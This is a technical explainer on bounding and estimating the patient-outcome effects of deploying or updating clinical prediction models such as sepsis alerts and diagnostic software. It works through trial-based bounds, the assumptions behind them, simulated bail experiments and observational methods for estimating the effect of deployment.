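For π_01, nobody with X = 0 had an alert in the trial, so survival in that group could be anything from 0 to 1. For X = 1, survival is between 0.9425 and 1. The other two groups get no alert.

- L(π_01) = (0 + 0.9425 + 0.3 + 0.2)/4 = 0.361
- U(π_01) = (1 + 1 + 0.3 + 0.2)/4 = 0.625

Here are all five options together.

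| Predictor | Accuracy | True survival | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | – | 0.300 | – |
| π_1 | 0.425 | 0.436 | – |
| π_2 | 0.375 | 0.569 | – |
| π_123 | 0.475 | 0.711 | 0.704 to 0.825 |
| π_01 | 0.625 | 0.481 | 0.361 to 0.625 |

These are exact values calculated from the equations, whereas Chen and Oberst estimate theirs from 5,000 simulated patients.

π_01 is much more accurate, but π_123 saves far more patients. The group with X = 0 is the most likely to have the disease, which makes alerts there accurate, but an alert raises their survival by only 10 to 20 percentage points. It adds at least 50 points in every other group. The old trial is enough to show which predictor is better, because even the highest possible survival under π_01 is below the lowest possible survival under π_123. A developer who went by accuracy would choose the wrong one.

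### How much the result depends on the assumptions

That comparison needs both monotonicity and the neutral output.

| Assumptions | π_123 | π_01 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.704 to 0.825 | 0.361 to 0.625 |
| Without the neutral output | 0.704 to 1 | 0.361 to 1 |
| Without monotonicity | 0.075 to 0.825 | 0.125 to 0.625 |

If we drop either assumption, the ranges overlap and the trial no longer shows which predictor is better. Both new predictors are more accurate than any in the trial, so monotonicity gives only lower limits, and every upper limit below 1 comes from patients who get no alert. This will usually be the case, since developers rarely release an update that performs worse.

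The bounds depend just as much on the choice of performance measure. Suppose nurses respond to precision instead of accuracy. The precision of π_1 is 70 percent, because it alerts only for a group in which 70 percent have the disease. The precision of π_123 is 60 percent, so it now performs worse than π_1. For X = 1, the 0.9425 from π_1's arm becomes an upper limit, and the lower limit falls to 0. The bounds for π_123 widen to between 0.469 and 0.811. The bounds for π_01 do not change, because its precision of 80 percent is still higher than π_1's, but the two ranges now overlap. The trial data don't show which measure nurses respond to, so the analyst has to decide.

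Accuracy is an odd choice in this simulation. At least half of every group has the disease, so a predictor that alerts for everybody has the highest possible accuracy, 0.675. Under the equations, nurses therefore trust it the most, and its survival rate is 0.768, higher than that of any of the five options. But Chen and Oberst included M in their model because they expect staff to ignore an alert that always fires.

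### From trial records to an estimate

Chen and Oberst estimate each bound from trial records, without knowing the equations, by taking a weighted average over all the patients in the trial. Suppose each of the three arms has a third of the patients. For the lower bound on π_123, a patient with X = 1 counts as 3Y if the hospital ran π_1, and as 0 otherwise. The factor of 3 makes up for the two-thirds of such patients who were in the other arms. A patient with X = 2 or 3 counts as 3Y if the hospital ran π_2, and as 0 otherwise. Patients with X = 0 had no alert in any arm, so each counts as Y.

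In general, if S(X) is the set of arms that provide the limit for a patient with inputs X, the patient counts as

Y · 1{D ∈ S(X)} / P(D ∈ S(X)),

where 1{·} is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If no arm provides a limit, the patient counts as Y_min or Y_max. The design of the trial fixes the probabilities, so the analyst doesn't need a statistical model of who survives.

The confidence interval runs from the estimated lower bound minus its margin of error to the estimated upper bound plus its own. For π_123 and 5,000 patients, the margins are about 0.034 and 0.011, so a typical interval would be 0.67 to 0.84. The lower end is still well above the 0.569 survival under π_2, the best predictor in the trial.

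However, Chen and Oberst calculate these margins as though patients were independent, so the margins are probably too narrow for a trial that assigns whole hospitals. The weights are based on the planned share of patients in each arm, so they can add another error if the arms turn out unequal. If 40 percent of patients were in π_2's arm and 30 percent in each of the others, the estimated lower bound would be about 0.76 instead of 0.70. Using the actual shares fixes this.

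The method also assumes that M is known exactly, but developers measure it on a limited number of records. If two predictors perform about equally well, a small error in M can reverse their order, which turns a lower bound into an upper bound.

### Why more patients would not narrow the bounds

A bigger trial of the same predictors would shrink the margins of error around the bounds but would not change the bounds themselves. Chen and Oberst prove this by constructing two causal models that satisfy all three assumptions and generate identical trial data. Average survival under π_e equals the lower bound in one model and the upper bound in the other.

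For patients with X = 1, the trial shows survival after an alert at only one accuracy, 0.425, where it is 0.9425. In the pessimistic model, survival after an alert is 0 at any lower accuracy and stays at 0.9425 at any higher accuracy. In the optimistic model, it is 0.9425 at any accuracy up to 0.425 and 1 at any higher accuracy. Both models are consistent with all the trial data.

The theorem requires analysts to take each limit from the arm closest in performance. Pooling all the worse-performing arms uses more patients and also gives a valid lower limit, but that limit may be lower than necessary.

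A slight improvement in accuracy is unlikely to raise survival from 94 to 100 percent, and an analyst willing to rule out such jumps could get much narrower bounds. If we assume that ten extra points of accuracy add at most two points to survival after an alert, the bounds for π_123 become 0.704 to 0.717, which still include the true 0.711. But the two-point limit has to come from outside this trial, because each group had alerts at only one level of accuracy.

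### Individuals and averages

Chen and Oberst state monotonicity for every individual patient. No trial can check that, since each patient has only one output at one level of performance. Their proof needs only that E[Y(r, m) | X = x] never falls as m rises, because each step compares average survival among patients with the same X and the same output. For the neutral output, the proof needs only that performance makes no difference to average survival among patients with the same X.

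The weaker assumptions give the same bounds. The pessimistic and optimistic models already reach both ends of the range, and because they satisfy the individual versions of the assumptions, they also satisfy the average versions. So Chen and Oberst need only the average versions, which allow a few patients to do worse with a more trusted alert, as long as others with the same X gain at least as much in total.

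### Testing the assumptions

A trial with several predictors can check consequences of two of the assumptions. To test monotonicity, researchers take the patients for whom two predictors give the same output and compare survival between the two arms. If survival is lower under the better-performing predictor, by more than chance would explain, monotonicity is false. To test the neutral output, they compare survival between two arms, one of which can be the control arm, among patients who would get no alert in either. A difference greater than chance would explain shows that giving no alert isn't neutral.

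Passing these tests is weak evidence, because important violations can be hard to detect. In the example with thresholds, the alert saved ten patients in every thousand. Suppose nurses came to trust it and checked less often on the 900 patients without an alert, and survival among those patients fell by one percentage point. Nine more patients in every thousand would die, cancelling almost all of the benefit. Detecting a fall of that size with 80 percent power takes about 9,700 patients without an alert in each arm, and more once we allow for differences between hospitals.

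The monotonicity test can also miss harm because it averages over patients. When two predictors agree, it is usually because neither issues an alert. If they agree on 900 such patients and on only 50 who get an alert, a ten-point fall in survival among those 50 lowers survival across all 950 by about half a point. Testing only the patients with alerts is more sensitive and equally valid, because monotonicity must hold for each kind of patient. Even this test can miss harm to one kind of patient if another kind benefits.

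Chen and Oberst recommend trials with several predictors that fire for different patients and have a range of reasonable performance levels. Predictors that fire for different patients provide data on more kinds of alert, but researchers can test monotonicity only where predictors fire for the same patients. In the simulation, π_1 and π_2 never alert for the same group, so the trial provides data on alerts for three of the four groups, but researchers cannot use it to test whether performance affects survival after an alert. Zhang and colleagues add that an assumption could hold for every predictor in a trial and still fail for a later one.

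### Trusting an alert that is wrong

The main objection to monotonicity is over-reliance, the tendency of staff to follow a trusted predictor even when it is wrong. According to Zhang and colleagues, the original assumption was meant for alerts whose false alarms do not harm individuals.

How much this matters depends on the relative costs of acting on right and wrong alerts. Suppose better performance raises the share of alerts that staff act on by s. Among patients with the same X, a share q have sepsis. Treatment raises the survival of those who have it by b and lowers the survival of those who don't by h. Average survival after an alert then changes by

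s × [q·b − (1 − q)·h].

If antibiotics save ten in every hundred patients with sepsis and kill one in every hundred without it, they save more patients than they kill whenever q, the share with sepsis, is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. Average monotonicity then holds even though individual monotonicity fails, so the bounds are still correct. In the earlier comparison of two thresholds, one in eight of the extra alerts between scores of 4 and 7 was correct, or 12.5 percent, slightly above the 9 percent needed.

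Diagnostic software is more worrying because if a radiologist trusts a wrong suggestion and misses the real disease, the harm may be as large as the benefit of a correct one. In that case, average survival improves only for types of patients for whom the software is right more than half the time. For other patients, the lower bound may be too high, and a hospital could mistake a harmful update for a safe one.

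### Reusing patients from an old trial

Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, get a single estimate instead of a range by assuming that performance makes no difference when two predictors agree about a patient. Researchers testing a new version can then reuse the old trial's records for patients whom both versions flag as high-risk, and recruit new patients mainly from those whom only the new version flags. If c is the share of the new version's high-risk patients whom the old version also flags, the effect of treatment among everyone the new version flags is

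Δ = c · Δ_both + (1 − c) · Δ_new,

where Δ_both is the effect among patients whom both flag, and Δ_new the effect among those whom only the new version flags.

When the two trials would need the same number of patients, the saving is c. In a simulated trial of extra MRI scans for women at high risk of breast cancer, the old predictor had flagged 46.6 percent of the women flagged by the new one. Reusing those women's records avoided recruiting 9,503 of the 20,392 participants and saved about $2.85 million in scans.

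Nercessian and colleagues compared the 5 percent of cases that each predictor rated riskiest, and found that the overlap varied widely between real predictors. Two sepsis predictors of the same type, one with extra inputs, had an overlap of 64.8 percent. But one of the breast cancer predictors shared only 2.5 percent of its high-risk cases with an earlier program, which had learned to estimate breast density instead of cancer risk.

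In the simulation with four groups, the assumption that performance doesn't matter gives a survival rate of 0.704 for π_123, the same as the lower bound and slightly below the true 0.711. The error is small because performance has little effect in that simulation. It would be larger if nurses often ignored one version and usually followed the other.

The assumption is easier to believe in the trials Nercessian and colleagues mainly have in mind, where the predictor only selects high-risk patients and the researchers randomize the treatment itself. A woman in the MRI arm is supposed to get a scan whichever predictor flagged her, so the staff's trust in the predictor has little chance to affect her care. With a sepsis alert, however, a nurse decides each time whether to act. Nercessian and colleagues assume that clinicians follow the recommendations, and in their checklist for reusing data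 they tell investigators to compare how often clinicians did so in each trial.

Bounds can also show which new patients would be most useful to follow up. For π_01, the bounds are 0.264 apart, and 0.25 of that comes from the group with X = 0. Researchers could run π_01 in some hospitals and follow up only this group, a quarter of all patients. They would then know average survival to within about 0.014, apart from sampling error, without assuming that performance is irrelevant.

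Either way, the old trial has to remain relevant to today's patients. Nercessian and colleagues give the example of high-risk women who now receive tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer. Fewer of them would develop cancer than similar women in the old trial, so the old records would be misleading. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, point out that international guidelines changed the definition of sepsis in 2016. Such a change alters the measured performance of every sepsis predictor, even if the software is unchanged. Chen and Oberst's bounds also require the trial to remain relevant, because their equations for X and Y must describe the hospitals that will use π_e as well as those in the trial.

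### Trials of predictors that keep changing

Some researchers would build updates into the trial. In an adaptive platform trial, one of the designs that Fosset and colleagues review, new versions join as extra arms and old ones drop out. Each added version gives Chen and Oberst's method survival data at another level of performance, and perhaps for alerts that no earlier version raised. But a version that joins in the third year is tested on different patients from one that ended in the first, so researchers should compare each version's patients with control patients from the same period.

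In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) go further and propose trials of systems that learn continuously while in use. They have large language models in mind. In such a trial, an arm no longer corresponds to one predictor, so the equation Π = f_Π(D) fails. The trial can measure the effect of adopting the whole system, including how it updates. Knowing that effect is useful to a hospital that will let the system keep learning, but it doesn't show whether next year's version will be better than this year's.

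*Clinical trials for continuously monitored and updated AI systems*, a short article by van Amsterdam, Oberst and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, also addresses this problem. Zhang and colleagues cite it among works that call for treating AI systems as interventions.

If a developer retrains the sepsis alert on the first 1,000 patients during a study, their outcomes also help determine which later patients get an alert. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) handles this in a regression discontinuity study by also accounting for the scores each patient would have had from the other versions of the alert. After one update, for example, every patient has a score from the old version and a score from the new one, and researchers compare patients who are similar on both. The paper's simulations also showed that updating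 too early or too often can make a predictor follow random variation in the latest patients instead of real patterns.

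## Using the correctness of individual predictions to narrow the bounds

If a developer lowers the threshold of a sepsis alert, some patients will get an alert for the first time. Under Chen and Oberst's assumptions, their survival rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, because no similar patient in the trial had an alert. But the hospital may have found out later which of them had sepsis. Zhang and colleagues use these true labels to determine counterfactual correctness, which is whether the new predictor's output would have been right for each patient. The developer checks this by running the new predictor on the old trial's records. If a correct alert never does harm, then for patients with sepsis, the survival rate without an alert, taken from the trial's control arm, is a lower limit on the survival rate with one.

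### Two assumptions about right and wrong outputs

The correctness assumption concerns a patient whose true label is z. For every wrong output r and any two levels of performance m and m′,

Y(z, m) ≥ Y(r, m′).

This condition is strong because it covers every pair of performance levels. It requires, for example, that a patient with sepsis do at least as well after an alert that staff barely trust as after no alert from an excellent predictor.

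The trust assumption compares the same output at two levels of performance. If m < m′, then

- Y(z, m) ≤ Y(z, m′) for the correct output z
- Y(r, m) ≥ Y(r, m′) for a wrong output r.

Trusting the output more therefore helps when it is right and harms when it is wrong, which answers the over-reliance objection to the 2025 bounds. Zhang and colleagues also keep the neutral output and the known limits on Y.

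Some experimental evidence supports the idea that wrong outputs do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments in written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Without software, the clinicians made the right treatment decision 62 percent of the time. When the software showed them a wrong prediction, this fell to 50 percent. The study used only one predictor, so it did not test whether a more trusted one would have done more damage.

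### The sepsis alert with true labels

The earlier sepsis example shows what the labels add. The old alert fires above a score of 7 and is right half the time, while the new one fires above 4 and is right a quarter of the time. Suppose that staff respond to overall precision, and that the survivors in the trial are split between patients with and without sepsis as follows.

| Score | Sepsis | Patients per 1,000 | Survivors without alert | Survivors with old alert | Survivors with new alert |
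|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 7 | yes | 50 | 28 | 39 | 28 to 39 |
| Above 7 | no | 50 | 47 | 46 | 46 to 47 |
| 4 to 7 | yes | 25 | 15 | no data | 15 to 25 |
| 4 to 7 | no | 175 | 165 | no data | 0 to 165 |
| Below 4 | either | 700 | 665 | no data | 665 |

Patients with sepsis and a score above 7 get a correct alert from either version, but staff trust the new one less. The old alert therefore gives an upper limit of 39 survivors, and the control arm gives a lower limit of 28. For patients without sepsis, the alert is wrong, so less trust means less harm, and the old alert gives the lower limit while the control arm gives the upper one.

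Adding up the last column gives between 754 and 941 survivors, compared with 665 to 950 under the 2025 assumptions. Most of the narrowing comes from the 100 patients who had alerts in the trial. For the 200 patients with scores between 4 and 7, the width of the range only shrinks from 200 survivors to 175, because the assumptions don't limit the harm from a false alert.

In general, suppose a group gets alerts for the first time. A share q of them have the condition, s_1 is the survival rate of those patients without an alert, and s_0 is the rate for the others. The width of the bounds for this group is

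q(1 − s_1) + (1 − q)s_0.

The labels are therefore least helpful when people with the condition usually do badly and people without it usually do well, which is true of most diseases worth an alert.

A limit on the harm from false alerts would narrow the bounds much more. Above a score of 7, false alerts lowered survival by two percentage points, from 94 to 92 percent. If they do no more harm than this between 4 and 7, at least 161 or 162 of the 175 patients survive, and the total is between about 916 and 941, compared with 920 without the alert. The two-point limit would need a medical justification, but it is easier to justify than a limit on the effect of alerts in general, because it concerns only unnecessary treatment.

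### Four ways to find a lower limit

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the general method with the example of software that suggests diagnoses to radiologists. Their trial has three predictors, π_1, π_2 and π_3, with precisions of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 for a certain kind of patient. The new predictor, π_e, has a precision of 0.7. For one of these patients, who has pneumonia, π_1 suggests bronchitis, while π_2, π_3 and π_e suggest pneumonia.

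To find the lower limit for this patient, an analyst goes through four branches and stops at the first that applies.

1. **Neutral.** If π_e deferred to the radiologist and some arm had done the same, survival in that arm would be the answer, whatever the performance. Here π_e makes a suggestion, so the analyst moves on.
2. **Monotonic.** The analyst looks for an arm with the same output that should do no better than π_e. Since the suggestion is correct, this would have to be an arm with equal or lower precision. π_2 and π_3 both have higher precision, so neither qualifies.
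3. **Correct.** π_e is right and π_1 was wrong. Survival among similar pneumonia patients in π_1's arm is therefore a lower limit. If several arms had been wrong, the analyst would use the one with the highest survival.
4. **Default.** If none of these had applied, the limit would be Y_min, which is zero for survival.

The upper limit comes from π_2, which made the same correct suggestion and is the closest of the better-performing predictors. If 70 percent of such patients survived under π_1 and 85 percent under π_2, the range for π_e would be 70 to 85 percent. Without the true label, the range would be 0 to 85 percent.

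If the patient had bronchitis instead, π_2 would give the lower limit, because radiologists would follow its wrong suggestion more often than π_e's, and π_1 would give the upper limit, because its suggestion would be right.

A control arm counts as a predictor that always gives the neutral output. For a sepsis alert, the neutral output is silence, which is also correct for a patient without sepsis, so the control arm could give upper limits for false alerts. When the neutral output is deferral to a radiologist, it includes no diagnosis and is never correct, so a control arm can't give an upper limit for a wrong diagnosis.

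### Information the bounds leave out

Chen and Oberst proved that their bounds were as narrow as their assumptions allowed. Zhang and colleagues do not claim this for their bounds, because their correctness assumption applies to each individual but their bounds use only averages.

Suppose two predictors in a trial were both wrong about a certain kind of patient, and 75 percent survived under each. The lower limit on survival under a correct new predictor, π_e, is then 75 percent. The assumption also implies that any patient who would survive under either wrong output would survive under the correct one. If the same quarter of patients would die under both predictors, the lower limit is still 75 percent. If the patients who would die under one predictor would all survive under the other, everybody would survive under π_e. The trial cannot distinguish these cases, since each patient was in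 only one arm.

The missing information is a cross-world quantity, like the effect of nurses' trust in the earlier example. As with the 2025 bounds, the proof only requires the assumption to hold on average for each kind of patient.

### What the analyst has to estimate

Chen and Oberst could calculate their bounds by weighting recorded outcomes, and they treated each predictor's performance as known. The new method requires three things that theirs did not.

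The analyst needs a statistical model of the outcome for each combination of inputs, true label and predictor. Zhang and colleagues correct this model using the patients who were actually in the arm. If the model predicts an outcome of μ(X, Z) in arm j, each patient counts as

μ(X, Z) + 1{Π = π_j} · (Y − μ(X, Z)) / P(Π = π_j | X).

For example, suppose the model predicts 75 percent survival, the true rate is 80 percent, and half of all patients were in the arm. Patients in the arm count as 0.75 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.85 on average and the others as 0.75, which gives the correct overall rate of 0.80. Zhang and colleagues fit the model on one part of the data and calculate the bounds on another, so that the model can't memorize the outcomes it predicts.

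The analyst must also pick the arm with the highest survival from among the wrong arms, which is risky when the estimated rates are noisy. If two of these arms both have a true survival rate of 75 percent but are estimated at 72 and 78 percent, the analyst will pick the one estimated at 78, and the lower limit will be too high.

Finally, the analyst must estimate performance for each kind of patient, and an error can rank the predictors wrongly. Zhang and colleagues prove that their confidence intervals are valid in large samples if close ties in outcomes or performance are rare. Successive versions of the same software might violate this condition because they may behave identically for whole groups of patients. The researchers note that their condition on performance is stronger than necessary.

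### Five experiments with simulated judges

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on records of the 1,891 defendants in the Dane County bail experiment. They used the defendants' real characteristics and real risk scores, which rate the risk of missing a court date from 1 to 6. They used the cases in which the judge saw no printout to estimate how bail decisions and missed court dates depend on those characteristics.

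They simulated everything else, including the trial arms, the alerts, the judge's decisions and whether each person came to court. In the simulation, an alert makes a judge more likely to demand bail, especially if the alert has high precision. The true label Z is whether the person would miss court if released without bail, and the simulation provides it for everybody. The outcome Y is 1 for somebody who comes to court without posting bail, 0.91 for somebody who comes after posting it, 0.09 for somebody who misses court without bail, and 0 for somebody who misses court despite bail.

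The first two experiments use a trial with a control arm and an arm with an alert for scores above 3. The others use only records from before any alert existed, which the method treats as a trial with only a control arm.

| Experiment | New predictor | Share with alert | Bounds | Width | Width with 2025 method | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alert above 1 | 80.2% | 0.430 to 0.761 | 0.331 | 0.704 | 0.726 |
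| 2 | Alert from a new risk score | 45.6% | 0.616 to 0.737 | 0.121 | 0.362 | 0.728 |
| 3 | Alert above 3 | 28.1% | 0.624 to 0.764 | 0.140 | 0.281 | 0.696 |
| 4 | Alert above 1 | 80.2% | 0.349 to 0.803 | 0.454 | 0.802 | 0.695 |
| 5 | As in 3, with missing labels | 28.1% | 0.586 to 0.790 | 0.204 | 0.281 | 0.697 |

The true average lay inside the bounds every time, including in all 100 repetitions of the first experiment with new random draws. In experiments 3 and 4, the width of the bounds under the 2025 method equals the share of people who get an alert, because none of them had one before. The new method's bounds are narrower, but they still leave many people without a useful lower limit. In the first experiment, 37 percent of defendants fell into the default branch.

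The 2026 method differs from the older one in several ways, so the researchers tested some of the changes separately on the first experiment. Letting performance vary by age group left the width of the older method's bounds at 0.704, and using the new style of estimation reduced it only to 0.700. They conclude that most of the improvement comes from counterfactual correctness. This is weak evidence about whether subgroup performance matters elsewhere, because only one predictor in the trial ever raised an alert.

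### Labels that don't match behaviour

Zhang and colleagues designed the judges' behaviour themselves and do not claim it is realistic. There also seems to be a more specific problem, which makes the method look better than it should.

The width reported for the third experiment, 0.140, is smaller than the formula above would suggest. In that experiment, 12.8 percent of defendants get a correct alert and 15.3 percent a wrong one. If judges released everybody without bail, the outcome would be 0.09 for people who would miss court and 1 for the others, so the width would be 0.128 × 0.91 + 0.153 × 1, or about 0.27. Even if judges demanded bail from four in ten of these people and all of them then came to court, the width would be about 0.22.

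The likely explanation is that the simulation drew each person's label separately from whether they came to court, so a defendant labelled as someone who would miss court might be released and still turn up. The results for individual defendants support this explanation. Of the 13 that Zhang and colleagues list, four who get a wrong alert have a true expected outcome 0.001 above the theoretical upper limit. A wrong alert should never improve the outcome, but in the simulation it slightly does.

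If this is right, labels that matched behaviour would have given a width of 0.22 to 0.27 in the third experiment, only a little below the older method's 0.281. The theorem is unaffected, but the experiments are weak evidence of how much the bounds would narrow in practice.

### Correct alerts that may do harm

A trial raises doubts about the correctness assumption. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin et al., 2021) tested an alert for a sudden loss of kidney function on 6,030 patients in six US hospitals. The alert applied the standard definition to blood results, so it was correct in all but 11 cases, which were caused by laboratory errors. The trial randomized whether doctors saw the alert for each patient.

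Overall, 8.9 percent of patients in both groups died within 14 days. But in the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6 percent of patients with an alert died, compared with 8.6 percent of those without one. Wilson and colleagues could not explain the difference. Extra intravenous fluids did not seem to account for it. The researchers suggest that the alert may have distracted doctors from more important care or led them to do something unnecessary. They divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the data, and they describe the result as hypothesis-generating.

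If the harm was real, the bounds would have been wrong for those two hospitals. The control group's survival rate of 91.4 percent would have been the lower limit for patients with a correct alert, but only 84.4 percent of those patients survived. The assumption can be tested by comparing patients for whom one arm was right and another wrong, but a test pooling all six hospitals would not have shown a violation.

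Other evidence on kidney alerts is less alarming. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. The alerts were not associated with lower mortality, though fewer patients' kidney injuries got worse and more patients had dialysis. The correctness assumption allows a correct alert to have no effect, and fails only if the alert makes things worse.

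For the same reason, a doctor or judge who ignores correct outputs does not violate the assumption. Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that people may ignore recommendations selectively, which can remove the benefit without reversing it. The assumption fails if someone acts against the output, for example if a judge who resents the software releases a person because it recommended bail.

The supposedly neutral output can also affect decisions. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, some clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions. They failed to give a needed treatment 42 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent when they worked without software. Some may have taken the message as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, although all had confirmed that it did not mean this. Clinicians who had used such tools before showed little of this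 effect, but the study was too small to compare the groups reliably. Treating deferral as the same as having no software would have made the new predictor look safer than it was.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that analysts who doubt an assumption should drop its branch. The patients in that branch then fall into the default branch, and the bounds are wider but still valid.

### Labels that are missing or change

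The method works best for diagnoses that doctors can later confirm for every patient. In the bail example, the label is unknown for anyone the judge required to post bail, so some labels are missing because of the decision that the alert influences.

Zhang and colleagues' method can handle simpler kinds of missing data. Suppose whether a label is missing depends only on the recorded inputs X and chance, and every kind of person has some chance of having a label. The analyst can then use the correct and monotonic branches for people with labels and the default branch for the rest. The neutral branch doesn't require a person's own label, because it can use the average outcome for everyone with the same X.

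Bail does not meet these conditions. Judges see things that the records omit, so the people they release may be more likely to come to court than others with the same recorded history. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only bounds in this situation, because its exact answers require labels to be missing at random. Even if judges saw only what was in the records, everyone with a label would be someone they had released, so the outcomes would not show the effects of bail.

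The fifth experiment broke the conditions by hiding the label of everyone from whom the simulated judge demanded bail. The width of the bounds rose from 0.140 to 0.204, and they still contained the true value. This is only mildly reassuring, because the simulated judges knew nothing that was absent from the records, and the labels seem to have had little connection with behaviour.

An output can also change the label. In Wilson and colleagues' trial, doctors recorded a diagnosis of kidney injury for 70 percent of patients with an alert and 63 percent of those without one, although nearly all the patients had the injury. If an analyst used the recorded diagnosis as Z, the alert would appear correct more often simply because doctors had seen it.

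Comparing survival between the two groups would then be misleading too. Suppose 88 percent of the patients whom doctors would diagnose without an alert survive. Suppose also that the extra patients diagnosed because of the alert have milder injuries, and 95 percent of them survive. Among patients with a recorded diagnosis, survival would be 88.7 percent with the alert and 88 percent without it, even if the alert saved nobody.

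Using blood results instead of diagnoses would reduce this problem, but doctors who saw the alert also ordered slightly more blood tests. A safer label would come from tests that every patient has at fixed times, or from reviewers who don't know which patients had an alert.

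## Estimating the effect of deployment without randomizing it

Hospitals in England have generally introduced digital sepsis alerts without randomizing them, according to Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025) in *Digital innovation in healthcare*. These hospitals have only ordinary records for learning about an alert's effect, and the records from before a hospital turns the alert on cover only patients treated without it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, work out what a hospital can learn from these records and what else it would have to collect.

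### A switch for deployment

In their causal model, D is a switch. When D = 0, the software may calculate an output, but the output can't affect the outcome because nobody sees it. When D = 1, it can. In the notation used so far, the equations are:

- X = f_X(ε_X, ε_XY)
- R = Π(X)
- Y = f_Y0(X, ε_XY, ε_Y) if D = 0
- Y = f_Y1(X, R, ε_XY, ε_Y) if D = 1

Y = 1 now means a bad outcome, such as a patient's condition getting seriously worse. X and Y share the noise term ε_XY, so the model allows for hidden causes of both, such as frailty.

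The model doesn't allow for a hidden cause of both D and Y. D and Π have no equations because somebody outside the model sets them. That person may use results from earlier patients, but nothing about the current patients can influence the choice. A hospital that turned on its alert because a bad flu season was filling the wards would violate this assumption. The model also has no M, so it holds only if staff respond to an alert the same way whichever predictor produced it.

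Boeken and colleagues define three quantities that a hospital might want to know:

- The **deployment effect** is the change in the average outcome from turning the predictor on: τ(π) = E[Y | do(D = 1, Π = π)] − E[Y | do(D = 0)].
- The **retraining effect** is the change from replacing π with a retrained version π′: ρ(π′, π) = E[Y | do(D = 1, Π = π′)] − E[Y | do(D = 1, Π = π)].
- The **baseline predictor** is E[Y | X, do(D = 0)], the risk for a patient with inputs X when the software is off.

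The baseline predictor is provably the best one for an alarm if doctors treat a patient exactly when the predicted risk is higher than the risk that would remain after treatment, and if nobody gets the treatment while the software is off. Under these conditions, it leads to the fewest possible bad outcomes, with no more treatment than is needed to achieve that.

The second condition is unrealistic for sepsis, because doctors also give antibiotics without the software. If they already treat most patients with very low blood pressure, those patients may do fairly well while the software is off. The baseline predictor would then give them a low risk score, even though they do well only because they are treated.

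### Why records from one setting are not enough

None of the three quantities is identified from records of X and Y in a single setting. Suppose that 38 percent of a group of patients get worse with the software off. After deployment, the figure would stay at 38 percent if doctors ignored the alert, but might fall to 14 percent if they acted on it. Both possibilities fit the existing records, because no doctor in those records had seen an alert. Records from after deployment, in turn, don't show how patients would do with the software off.

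An analyst can run the new predictor on old records to find out which patients would have had an alert. But as Yang, Yang and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026), this doesn't show how clinicians would have responded, so that information has to come from elsewhere.

### Asking doctors what they would do

Boeken and colleagues solve this by measuring additional variables, W, that together with X make Y independent of D and Π. The obvious choice is the treatment, A. Suppose the alert can help patients only by changing their treatment, and no unrecorded factor influences both treatment and outcome. Then patients with the same vital signs and the same treatment have the same risk whether the software is on or off. Deployment changes only how many patients with given vital signs get each treatment.

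The hospital therefore needs outcomes from just one setting, but X and W from both. To predict the effect of turning the software on, it uses

E[Y | X = x, do(D = 1, Π = π)] = Σ_w E[Y | X = x, W = w, do(D = 0)] · P(W = w | X = x, do(D = 1, Π = π)).

Existing records provide the first factor on the right. The second is the share of patients who would get each treatment after deployment. The hospital can measure this by showing one doctor the prediction and asking what treatment they would give, while another doctor, who hasn't seen the prediction, decides what the patient actually gets.

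The method also works once the alert is in use. Doctors can write down a plan before the software shows them its output, so the hospital learns how they would have treated patients without the alert and doesn't have to turn it off.

To calculate the estimate, Boeken and colleagues use a procedure called repeated regression:

1. Fit a model that predicts Y from X and W, using the records that include outcomes.
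2. Use this model to fill in a predicted outcome for each patient in the other setting, where only X and W are known.
3. Average these predictions to get the average outcome in that setting. For the baseline predictor, fit a second model that predicts them from X alone.

The finished baseline predictor needs only X, so nobody has to record doctors' plans once it is in use.

For example, suppose 1,000 similar patients each have a 0.5 risk of getting worse without treatment and a 0.1 risk with it. Doctors now treat 30 percent of them, but when shown the predictor's output, they say they would treat 90 percent.

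- Software off: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38
- Software on: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14

The estimated deployment effect is −0.24, or 240 fewer patients getting worse per 1,000. The hospital made this estimate before the software affected any patient's care.

### When doctors know more than the records

The estimate can be badly wrong if doctors base treatment on something the records omit. Suppose half of the 1,000 patients are severely ill in a way a doctor can see at the bedside but nobody writes down.

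| Unrecorded severity | Patients | Treated now | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 500 | 270 | 60% | 40% |
| Mild | 500 | 30 | 20% | 10% |

Treatment helps both groups. But nine in ten treated patients are severe cases, so 111 of the 300 treated patients (37 percent) get worse, compared with 232 of the 700 untreated ones (33 percent). The treatment looks slightly harmful to an analyst who can't see severity.

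Now suppose that doctors who see the output would treat 450 patients in each group. The formula predicts that 366 patients would get worse, up from 343 today. The number would actually fall to 265. The estimate has the wrong sign, so the hospital would reject an alert that spares 78 patients in every thousand.

Recording severity and including it in W would fix this. But every such common cause has to be measured, which Boeken and colleagues acknowledge is restrictive. Liu and colleagues give a doctor's own assessment of the patient as an example of an unmeasured factor that can make treatment decisions far from random.

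A hospital can't test the assumption before deployment because it has no outcomes with the software in use. After deployment, it can check whether patients with the same X and the same treatment do as well as they did before. In this example, the share of treated patients who get worse would fall from 37 to 25 percent. That would reveal the problem, but too late to inform the decision to deploy.

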